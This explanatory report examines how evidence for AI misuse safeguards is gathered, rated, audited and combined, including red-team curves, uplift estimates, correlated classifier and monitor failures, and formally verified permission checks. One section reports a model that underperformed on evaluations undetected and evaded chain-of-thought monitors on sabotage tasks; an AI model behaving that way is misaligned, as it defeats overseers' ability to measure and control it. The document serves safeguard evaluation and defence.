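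For misuse, an improvement in attacks can matter as much as any update to the system, as when AISI announced its automated method for generating universal jailbreaks. The components that Srivastava lists all belong to the system or its monitoring, so a developer would have to enter new attack methods separately as events that invalidate evidence. Otherwise the evidence would stand until its review date. Attacks have changed so quickly that a red-team result should probably be reviewed within months, but there is no data from which to calculate a specific date.

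### GPT-6 Astra and its less readable reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors can read this text for signs that the model intends to break a rule. This works only if the model puts its intentions into the text, and whether it does can change from one model to the next.

On September 3, 2026, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card describes the overall change in monitorability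 as "a substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI's results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless called it "very valid" to worry that models might come to disable or evade their monitors.

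In R-BED's terms, a test of a monitor that reads the chain of thought depends critically on the model. A new generation is a major change, so the results for Sol became invalid for Astra. The default rule was right in this case, because a developer who had carried the old results over would have overestimated the monitor. A classifier that reads only users' requests depends far less on the assistant, and its evidence might need only a review. OpenAI's tests also concerned misbehaviour by the model itself, so they don't show that the company's monitoring of users got worse.

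By contrast, OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, including in longer tasks. The same release therefore strengthened refusal training and weakened a form of monitoring. A single grade for all the safeguards would have hidden both changes.

The improvement did not last either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November system card for the next models, in which the company reports regressions in jailbreak resistance and says it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A favourable rating of Astra's refusals in September would have been a poor guide to the new model two months later.

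OpenAI's researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that reasoning becomes less readable partly because of greater capability, but also because of design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power, according to Inc. Russia. A team that shortened a model's reasoning to save computing power could therefore make a monitor less effective without changing the monitor itself. The researchers caution that a model's ability to alter its chain of thought is only an indirect sign of risk, because models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitoring.

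### How a proof lapses

Formal proofs also lapse. The seL4 proof covers particular code, and the developers have to update the proof when that code changes. But if the code and the proof's assumptions stay the same, the proof remains valid whatever new attacks appear.

A developer can also tell more reliably when a proof about code has lapsed than when a red-team report has. If a step in the proof no longer follows for the new code, the proof checker rejects the proof and identifies the step. A red-team report has no such check, so somebody has to remember that it no longer applies after the classifier changes. R-BED's register is a manual substitute for the automatic check, and it covers only the dependencies people thought to write down.

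The checker cannot detect a false assumption about the world outside the code. If engineers discover that a processor does not behave as the proof assumes, the proof remains logically correct but no longer guarantees anything about machines with that processor. Somebody has to list those assumptions and watch for news about them, much as a classifier's developer has to watch for new jailbreaks. But hardware assumptions may hold for years, while OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 changed several times before AISI could check the final version.

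## Who did the testing, and the argument that joins the evidence

Anyone with a copy of seL4's proof can run the proof checker and get the same result as the people who wrote it. A red-team result depends far more on who produced it, because the testers choose which inputs to try and how long to keep trying, and someone decides which findings to report.

### Why an outsider with good access counts for more

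Suppose a safeguard has a serious weakness. Let $q$ be the probability that a team finds it, and $r$ the probability that a weakness the team finds appears in its report. If a sound safeguard always gets a clean report, then a clean report multiplies the odds that the safeguard is sound by

$$\frac{1}{1 - qr}$$

In an invented example, a developer's own team knows the system well and finds the weakness 80% of the time, but only half of its findings reach the report, so a clean report multiplies the odds that the weakness is absent by 1.7. An outside team reports everything it finds, but it has only an ordinary user's account and finds the weakness 30% of the time, so its clean report multiplies the odds by only 1.4. If the outside team had the insiders' access and also found the weakness 80% of the time, the factor would be 5.

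This applies only to reports that find no problems. When a developer reports a weakness in its own product, readers have good reason to believe it, because the developer had an incentive to leave it out. OpenAI's statement that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor is credible for this reason.

*Frontier AI Auditing* explains why $r$ may be low inside a company. Managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early to keep a release on schedule, and members of a close team may stop voicing doubts. Outsiders usually have a low $q$ instead. In December 2025 most of them had only the access available to the public. An ordinary user sees only that something blocked a request, while a tester who can switch off the classifiers can learn whether the model would have refused without them.

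Outsiders who do get special access usually work under confidential contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish, which lowers $r$ for them too. Money can also lower $r$, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still expect the next contract to depend on it. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* says AI auditors probably couldn't stay below those limits, because there are so few leading developers to audit. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and UL Solutions, which assess products for a living and could gain from wider auditing.

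### Four degrees of independence

Srivastava's R-BED framework labels each piece of evidence by how far its producer is from the people who build or run the system.

- I0: the building or operating team assesses itself.
- I1: a separate team does the work but has the same reporting line.
- I2: an independent function inside the organisation, with its own reporting line, does the work.
- I3: an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome does the work.

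These labels describe who produced the evidence, whereas L0 to L3 on the control assurance ladder describe how well the evidence supports a safeguard. L3 requires independent confirmation, which has to come from an I2 or I3 party. A higher I label doesn't make a result correct, because an I3 tester who uses a poor set of requests will still get a poor result.

For severe harms, Srivastava does not accept evidence from I0 alone, and requires that the person who approves the release not be in charge of the evaluation or the business. A second team under the same manager would satisfy the first condition. That is a weak requirement for a chemical-weapons classifier, although the framework also expects such a safeguard to reach L3.

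An outside firm that the developer pays and that hopes for more work doesn't fit any of the four definitions exactly, because it is external but may depend commercially on the outcome. Many professional red teams are probably in this position, so a report should describe the payment and the contract, not just the label.

*Frontier AI Auditing* does not count even a company's internal audit department as independent enough for credible assurance. An internal test could therefore help a safeguard reach L3 without counting towards an outside audit.

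The labels are not standard. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a framework for checking the work of AI agents, also has levels I0 to I4 but defines them differently. Its I1 can be the same AI checking its work in a fresh context, and its I3 is an authenticated checker who cannot alter the work, the policy or the criteria. Only I4 requires organisational independence. "I3 evidence" could therefore mean a report from an outside laboratory or a check by someone in the same organisation.

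### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades whole audits rather than individual pieces of evidence. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company's safety and security. The costs and dates below are its January 2026 estimates, and it calls the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Methods | Readiness |
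|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through its programming interface; classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Private tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; all safeguards removable; safety cases, decision records and past incidents | Repeating a sample of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
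| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring, study of model internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and physical sites | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware tests, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

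The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements at face value. They can find glaring gaps between its policies and its documents, but not between its documents and what staff do. AAL-2 auditors can find that second kind of gap, along with carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume nobody is deliberately deceiving them. AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, and AAL-4 to catch even well-funded attempts to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

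The levels describe how thoroughly a company was examined, not how strong its safeguards are. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's classifiers are very poor. Experts could also attack a single classifier for a year without completing an AAL-2 audit, because they would not have examined how the company makes decisions. When a company advertises an "AAL-2 audit", customers still need to read the audit's conclusion.

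Some of the methods would still improve the evidence about a safeguard. AAL-2 auditors check that the model they examined is the one the public uses, because testers can receive a version with a configuration problem, as happened in AISI's work on GPT-5.5. Repeating a sample of the developer's tests is also a way to check whether its published figures are right, and it takes much less work than repeating all of them.

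Formal verification appears at AAL-4, in the software that records where models and data came from. Auditors would then have proof that their record-keeping software met its specification, but would still have to test the classifiers by attacking them.

### A rating set by the weakest stage

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a method that rates the system itself. Assessors interview everyone from executives to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and test results. For each stage of the system's life, from deciding its purpose to monitoring it in use, they grade both the team's process and the results as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

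The whole system then gets one of four ratings:

1. The assessors had too little access to judge.
2. They had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but evidence of best practice is missing.
4. The system meets best practice.

The first rating is useful because it keeps a refusal to cooperate from looking like an average result. On the AAL scale, by contrast, restricted access limits the level an audit can reach. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

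The weakest stage determines the overall rating, so excellent testing cannot make up for careless monitoring. This rule suits safeguards that depend on one another, since good detection achieves little if staff respond too late. It would underrate layers of blocking safeguards, where a harmful request has to get past every layer, including the strongest.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. Kim and colleagues call the results exploratory. The researchers who applied the method were on the team that designed it, and neither tool had to withstand people trying to misuse it. The ratings would need a separate trial on misuse safeguards, with red-teamers among the assessors.

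### From red-team hours to a curve

Even well-checked results need reasoning to connect them, because they come in different forms. A red team reports how many hours an attack took, a monitoring test gives a detection rate, and an audit ends in a written opinion. A safety case supplies that reasoning. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For example, if the evidence is that experts needed seven hours, an argument has to explain why seven hours is enough to deter a criminal.

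Clymer and colleagues wrote their example safety case to supply that argument for a hypothetical developer. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one possible way to connect safeguard tests to release decisions. The first part of the safety case is a five-step test.

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil the requests, in any order and any wording. Each answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.
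3. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer has fulfilled against the time that person has spent evading the safeguards. This produces one curve per person.
4. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately, such as account bans.
5. The developer combines the curves into one trend and extends it beyond the times it tested.

A curve contains more information than an average time per request. Suppose one red-teamer fulfils ten requests in ten hours at a steady rate of one an hour. Another gets nothing for nine hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfils all ten in the last hour. Both average an hour per request. If the same patterns continued, 50 requests would take the first person 50 hours and the second 14.

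Account bans are tested differently because banning the testers would waste their time. The developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team isn't allowed to try.

The hypothetical developer also retrains its safeguards every day on newly discovered jailbreaks. If the test used only daily updates, a red-teamer with a new jailbreak could get every request on the list fulfilled before the next one. The developer's experts expect a real novice to benefit from no more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

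### From the curve to a risk

The second part, the uplift model, estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Suppose novices make $a$ attempts a year to cause the harm, and each success does damage $D$ on average. If $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend, the expected damage per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

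The developer calculates the uplift by subtracting $R$ with no assistant from $R$ with the protected assistant available. The paper's formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This looks like a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for having no assistant.

The red-team results come in through the time that safeguards cost an attacker. If a novice would send $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected assistant, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Safeguards add $E(r)$ days of evasion, after which the novice has made the same progress:

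$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An invented example shows the calculation. Of every 100 novices who try, 80 give up after one month and 20 after four. They would send an unprotected assistant two requests a day, and the red team's curve implies that safeguards add half a day to each request. A day's progress therefore takes two days, so someone who persists for four months makes only the progress they would have made in two months with the unprotected assistant.

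| | Chance of success, one month | Chance of success, four months | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 3.2% | 0.8 |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 16% | 4.0 |
| Protected assistant | 0.25% | 4% | 1.0 |

The unprotected assistant would add 3.2 successes per 100 attempts, and the protected one adds 0.2. With five attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the protected assistant adds an expected 10 deaths a year.

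The developer compares this figure with a threshold it chose in advance. Most safety frameworks describe risk in words, so the developer must first turn a label such as "high" into a number. Clymer and colleagues suggest aiming for a risk comparable to that of a less capable model without safeguards. If the threshold in the example were 20 expected deaths a year, the developer could release the assistant.

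### The promise to respond within a month

A risk estimate made before release soon goes out of date, so the safety case also depends on the developer's promise to keep testing and act on the results. After release, the red team searches the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets on a budget a novice might have. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

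Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they test whether it would be short enough. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Novices still need months to finish their attempts, so the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. This result depends on the example's settings and on assuming that news of the jailbreak does not encourage more people to try. If an attacker could do the damage within days, a month would be far too long, and they leave that case unsolved.

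Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took under three weeks, so a month can be enough to block one reported technique. A developer whose testers kept finding universal jailbreaks, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, might have to restrict access to keep its promise.

### Three assumptions that could sink the case

The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than the threshold amount of risk. It depends on smaller claims, such as that there is no other dangerous route and that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. The outline resembles a mathematical proof, but many of its branches end in "expert assessment", which no proof checker can test. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They concede that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative.

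One assumption is that the red-teamers are at least as able as the attackers. The hypothetical developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them large bonuses for success, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. Apart from routine daily updates, it also avoids training the safeguards on the red team's attacks, because they might become good at stopping only those testers. A jailbreak published by an expert would undermine the assumption, as would evidence from real accounts that attackers were getting through faster than the testers had. In the example, if attackers needed a quarter of a day per request instead of half a day, the uplift would rise from 10 expected deaths a year to 49.

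The requests must also represent what attackers would ask. The evidence for this is expert judgement, and there may be little else before release. The assumption fails if attackers take a route that the experts overlooked, or split a task into questions that seem too harmless to be on the list. The model also assumes that novices would send a protected assistant the same requests in the same order as an unprotected one, but people who met a refusal might well look for an easier route. The developer could compare the list with the misuse that its monitoring detects, although this would miss attackers who evade monitoring. Before release, the developer could also ask several groups of experts to write separate lists and measure how much they overlap, which would take little effort.

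The weakest input is probably the guess about how long attackers persist. Nobody can run an experiment on this, and the people who have attempted large-scale attacks are few and unusual. If the 20 most persistent novices in the example kept going for eight months instead of four, and the chance of success kept rising with the square of the time spent, the uplift would be 34 expected deaths a year, above the threshold of 20, even though no safeguard or test result had changed. A well-documented case of someone persisting much longer than the experts expected would justify redoing the calculation. The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, which would be wrong if a capable assistant encouraged more people to try.

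Cautious guesses are only a partial answer, because the overestimates multiply. Doubling both the number of attempts and the damage per success to be safe would raise the original estimate from 10 to 40 and block the release. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates could "cry wolf". A developer should at least publish the result for a range of guesses, so that readers can see which guesses change the decision.

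Someone other than the developer should review the argument as well as the test results. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check that safety cases are complete and consistent and that their evidence is authentic. In an AAL-2 audit, auditors would verify most or all of the case. An outsider can judge whether the red team was skilled and whether the arithmetic is right, but can offer little more than another expert opinion on how long attackers persist.

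### What the rules require of auditors

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on July 6, 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

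An independent third party must then check every year whether the developer complies with the law, and assess its internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices. The law also has rules on screening auditors for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must publish a summary of each report, with redactions where appropriate, and share it with the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

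The requirement to follow accepted standards does not specify a level such as AAL-1 or AAL-2. In other industries, auditors give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, which require very different amounts of work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (2026), an opinion column, objects that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. The objection is fair in 2026, but the profession has until 2028 to develop.

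An audit of compliance may also show little about whether a safeguard works. The developer must publish a safety framework that describes how outsiders evaluate its safeguards. An auditor could confirm the developer's compliance with this framework without attacking any classifiers.

Davis Wright Tremaine noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits. California's approach, a registry of auditors, can help people find an auditor but does not determine how deep an audit goes. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and neither a place on a register nor a promise to hire an auditor amounts to an assurance level.

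## A worked rating of three safeguards

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI assistant that can answer advanced chemistry questions, but worries that some people will use it to make chemical weapons. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests for help making these weapons. A classifier checks every request and reply, and a monitor searches finished conversations for misuse. The developer built the classifier and the monitor from the same language model.

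The assistant and its test results are fictional. R-BED does not specify what evidence these safeguards need at each level, so the table below only illustrates how Srivastava's definitions could apply to them.

| Level | Refusal training | Classifier | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, Present | A record of the training and the model version | A record of the classifier's version, threshold and place in the service | A record of what the monitor reads and who receives its alarms |
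| L1, Designed | Out of reach | A review showing that every request and reply passes through it, that the assistant cannot switch it off, and that a crash blocks the reply | A review showing that the assistant cannot alter the logs, and that a named person learns of any breakdown |
| L2, Observed | Out of reach | Miss rates that stay below thresholds fixed before the test, even at the upper bound | A detection rate that stays above a threshold fixed before the test, even at the lower bound |
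| L3, Verified | Out of reach | Confirmation of those results by an independent party | The same, preferably with cases that the independent party plants |

L1 requires a control to fail safe. A monitor that reads finished conversations cannot block them, so failing safe can only mean that someone finds out quickly when the monitor breaks down.

### Refusal training

The developer switches off the classifier and sends the model 300 plainly worded harmful requests. The model answers none of them, which gives an upper bound of 0.99%, at 95% confidence, on the rate at which it answers such requests. A red team then breaks the refusal training in two hours.

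The ladder places refusal training at L0 whatever the tests show, so neither result changes its level. On these results, the claim that the model answers fewer than 1% of plainly worded requests is Supported, but a single answer would have raised the bound to about 1.6% and left the claim Unresolved. The claim that the model can withstand a skilled attacker for a working day is Refuted.

The two-hour result also makes the other safeguards more important. The developer should now assume that a skilled attacker who gets past the classifier will get an answer.

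### One classifier at two levels

The classifier is at L1 because it passes its design review, assuming the reviewers accept that a separate model counts as enforcement outside the assistant's judgement.

Before testing for L2, the developer sets two thresholds. The classifier may miss at most 1% of plainly worded harmful requests, and at most 10% of skilled attackers may find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. Testers send 3,000 plainly worded requests, and the classifier misses none. Ten red-teamers then spend 40 hours each looking for a universal jailbreak, and none finds one.

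| Claim about the classifier | Result | 95% upper bound | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses at most 1% of plainly worded requests | 0 of 3,000 missed | 0.1% | L2 |
| At most 10% of skilled attackers break it within 40 hours | 0 of 10 testers succeeded | 26% | L1 |
| The same claim, if the developer had hired more testers | 0 of 29 testers succeeded | 9.8% | L2 |
| At most 1% of skilled attackers break it within 40 hours | 0 of 29 testers succeeded | 9.8% | L1 |

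The classifier is the same in every row. It gets L2 for the first claim and L1 for the second because each trial of the second claim is one person's entire attempt, and the developer has paid for only ten.

The ten testers worked 400 hours in total, which sounds like more evidence than ten trials. It isn't. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, 400 hours without a jailbreak imply that finding one takes at least 134 hours on average. At that average, the share of attackers who would succeed within 40 hours is

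$$1 - e^{-40/134} \approx 0.26$$

This is the same 26%. The exercise establishes little about more persistent people. At the same hourly average, someone who kept going for 400 hours would succeed 95% of the time.

To get the classifier to L2 for the second claim, the developer needs 29 testers who all fail, and 1,160 hours of work. With the two-sided intervals that Srivastava uses for the refund agent, it would take 36 testers. The testers also have to work separately, because 29 testers who share what they learn amount to something closer to one trial than to 29 independent ones. A 1% threshold would require 299 testers and nearly 12,000 hours, about four times the effort of Anthropic's two-month bounty programme.

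Even the 10% threshold is generous to the developer. If 20 attackers each had a 10% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded, and that person could pass the jailbreak on to the others.

L1, not L2, is the relevant level for attackers who are prepared to spend weeks.

### The monitor

The team that built the monitor plants 200 staged cases of misuse, and the monitor flags 190 of them. The lower bound on its detection rate is 91.7%, above the 90% threshold that the developer fixed beforehand, so the monitor reaches L2. It would also have passed if it had flagged 188 cases, but not 187, because the lower bound would then have been below 90% even though the monitor had flagged 93.5% of the cases.

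Because the team tested its own work, the monitor can't be rated higher than L2. L2 is the minimum for a safeguard against chemical weapons, but under R-BED the developer can't rely on the monitor until someone outside the team has tested it.

The rating also covers detection alone. The developer would need separate results to show that staff respond to the alarms in time.

### How often both safeguards could miss

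A harmful conversation goes undetected if the classifier lets it through and the monitor then misses it. Suppose the planted cases were also plainly worded, so that both results apply to the same kind of misuse. The upper bounds on the miss rates are then 0.1% for the classifier and 8.3% for the monitor. If the safeguards fail independently, the developer can multiply these bounds to get 0.0083%, or about one harmful request in 12,000.

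If nobody knows how the failures are related, the developer has to use the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any two events. For miss rates $p_c$ and $p_m$, they are

$$\max(0,\ p_c + p_m - 1)\ \le\ P(\text{both miss})\ \le\ \min(p_c,\ p_m)$$

Here the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 0.1%, or one request in 1,000. The safeguards reach the upper limit if the monitor misses everything that the classifier misses. Assuming independence could therefore make the pair look twelve times as good as it is.

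The upper limit depends only on the better safeguard. It would still be 0.1% if the monitor caught one case in five. The monitor probably catches some of what the classifier lets through, but the developer can't use the monitor's own test to justify claiming a lower joint rate.

The product is also guaranteed at only 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low. To reach 95%, the developer would have to start from 97.5% bounds, which raises the product to 0.011%.

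### Reasons to doubt independence

The classifier and the monitor come from the same language model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied pairs of AI agents in which one hands its work to the other. Fixed rules, rather than a model, scored the 18,000 tasks in their main experiment. When both agents ran on the same model, they both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

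Using a different model for the second agent weakened the connection significantly. Choosing that model from a different company made no further detectable difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, as do models that are individually more accurate. The two studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Both suggest that the developer should at least use a different model for the monitor.

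The 90% figure can't be applied directly to safeguards, because the fictional classifier misses so much less than the monitor that even complete overlap would look small by this measure. If the monitor missed everything the classifier missed, both would fail in only 1.2% of the cases in which either failed, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. A developer who saw "1.2%" might well conclude that the safeguards rarely fail together, when they would be failing together as often as their miss rates allow. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that this kind of statistic depends on how often each component fails, and found that it can reverse the order of two conditions.

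A different model would not guarantee independence either. Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which is about whether rule-based and model-based checks on AI agents fail independently, cites this older result.

The fictional safeguards can illustrate this. Suppose 1% of harmful requests are hard to recognise. The classifier misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the others, which gives the overall miss rate of 0.1%. The monitor misses 90% of the hard ones and 7.5% of the others, or 8.3% overall. Within each group the two fail independently, yet the joint miss rate is

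$$0.01 \times 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09\%$$

This is eleven times the product of the overall rates and close to the Fréchet limit. Requests that are hard for every safeguard are enough to produce this result, even if the safeguards share no code or training data.

Adding more layers doesn't remove the problem. In the optimistic calculation in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail together one time in ten billion. If their dependence is unknown, all ten could fail together up to 10% of the time. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered guardrails, proves that if some share of failures has a common cause that defeats every layer, adding layers can't bring the certified joint miss rate below that share.

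### Measuring the overlap

The developer could replace the assumption with a measurement. The joint miss rate equals the classifier's miss rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on requests that got past the classifier. So the useful test is to give the monitor only such requests.

The developer has no failures to compare, because the classifier caught all 3,000. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had the same problem when it measured correlated failure among defences against jailbreaks. A guard model blocked 96% of the attacks, which left too few failures to compare with those of the other defences. The method is informative only for weak defences, and the paper leaves this as an open problem.

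The developer could partly solve this by testing the monitor on requests that got past an older version of the classifier, or past the current one at a more lenient threshold. If the monitor caught all 59 such requests, its miss rate on them would be at most 5%, and the joint bound would fall from 0.1% to 0.005%. The lower bound depends on these requests resembling the ones that will get past the classifier in normal use, which nobody can confirm until some do.

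*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software that AI models build and check, makes a similar distinction. It compares a checker's misses on independently planted flaws with its misses on the builder's own flaws. It also recommends measuring again whenever either model changes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that fitting a standard statistical model of dependence instead can give badly wrong results. If the model has the wrong form, more data narrows the interval around the wrong value, and nothing in the result reveals the mistake. They prefer to measure how often components succeed together and calculate the full range of joint rates that fits the measurements. In a four-stage system, adding four such measurements to the first ten narrowed that range by 86%.

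### Restricting access

R-BED allows five decisions about a system: Deploy, Restrict, Escalate, Remediate and Stop. The fictional assistant doesn't qualify for Deploy, because the claim about 40-hour attackers concerns a severe harm and is still Unresolved.

Restrict would allow a limited release only if the developer names a control outside the model that closes off this route to harm, and provides evidence that the control works. Offering the assistant to 5% of users would not count, because it would reduce the number of attackers with access but not stop those who still have it.

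Suppose the developer decides to admit only people whose identity and employer it has checked, with 50 requests a day each. A permission check in front of the assistant enforces this, and the developer proves that its code meets a specification. If the check allows a request from account $a$, then

$$a \in \text{approved accounts} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{requests used today by } a < 50$$

This specification is short enough for anyone to read. The proof does not cover whether the developer's vetting keeps attackers off the list, so the check satisfies the rule for Restrict only if the developer also has evidence that it does.

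*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a real system of this kind, a permission check for AI agents. Its core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. In the threat model, the agent may deliberately propose forbidden calls, and the check must still block them. An attempt uses up part of the agent's quota before the tool runs, so a failed attempt still counts against the quota.

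### The proof beside the three ratings

| | Refusal training | Classifier | Monitor | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports | The model answers under 1% of plain requests | It misses under 1% of plain requests; its resistance to skilled attackers is Unresolved | It flags over 90% of misuse like the planted cases | It stops every request from an unapproved account or above the daily limit |
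| Inputs covered | Requests like the 300 in the test | Requests like the 3,000 in the test | Conversations like the 200 planted ones | Every possible request |
| Remaining uncertainty | 5% chance that the bound is wrong, and doubt about whether the test was realistic | The same | The same | Whether the assumptions are true |
| A harmful request in new wording | May get an answer | May get through | May escape notice | Gets through if the account is approved and within its limit |
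| A newly published jailbreak | Can make the result worthless | Can make the result worthless | May or may not affect it | Has no effect |
| How an outsider can check | Repeat the tests with new requests | The same, with new attackers | Plant new cases | Rerun the proof checker, then examine the assumptions |
| Level | L0 | L2 for plain requests, L1 for skilled attackers | L2 | L1, and arguably L2 |

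The permission check has by far the strongest evidence, but that evidence supports a claim that isn't about chemistry. If an approved chemist asks for help with a weapon, the check will let the request through, as its specification requires. The evidence for the classifier is much weaker, but it is about the risk that worries the developer.

The last row shows a weakness in the ladder. The proof easily supports L1. L2 requires measured effectiveness, but Srivastava elsewhere accepts formal verification as evidence that a control works, so a lenient assessor could give L2 without further tests. A strict one might ask for 299 attempts from unapproved accounts. Either way, the check would get the same L2 as a classifier that had withstood 29 testers, even though the proof covers every request and the classifier's test doesn't rule out that almost one attacker in ten would succeed.

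### What the permission check takes for granted

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues list each claim beside the assumptions that remain. None of the proofs covers the complete system. They all assume that ordinary Python code correctly translates the policy and passes calls to the proved core, and that the tools behave as described.

The proofs also assume one call at a time. In the fictional check, an account with one request left could send two at the same moment and get both through if the program reads the count twice before updating it. Agenra's code uses a lock to make the second call wait. If a developer copied the proof but not the lock, the proof would still be valid but would not apply to their system.

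A proof can also be valid for a policy that nobody should have adopted. In one of Agenra's test cases, an agent may send a report once. Raising the limit to two preserves everything the agent could do before, and the software correctly certifies this, but the agent can now send the report twice, which the task was supposed to forbid. Similarly, if someone raised the fictional assistant's daily limit from 50 to 5,000 and updated the specification to match, the proof could still be valid.

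*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence on how such errors are found. It describes a four-year project to replace the program that decides who may do what in Amazon's cloud services. The program runs more than a billion times a second. The new version has 2,751 lines of implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. To check the specification itself, the team proved 52 properties they expected it to have, such as that an explicit denial overrides any permission.

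They then ran the new program beside the old one on real traffic and compared the decisions. This revealed seven mismatches, all caused by the specification rather than the proofs or the tools. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates because they seemed unnecessary, but the old program used them, and they occasionally changed the decision. The final version agreed with the old one on $10^{15}$ decisions before it took over in 2024.

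If those decisions were independent trials, they would put an upper bound of about three in a quadrillion on the mismatch rate. No classifier for harmful requests could be tested this way, because no existing program can supply the right answers. Amazon's testing and proof both succeeded, and both depended on having a definite right answer.

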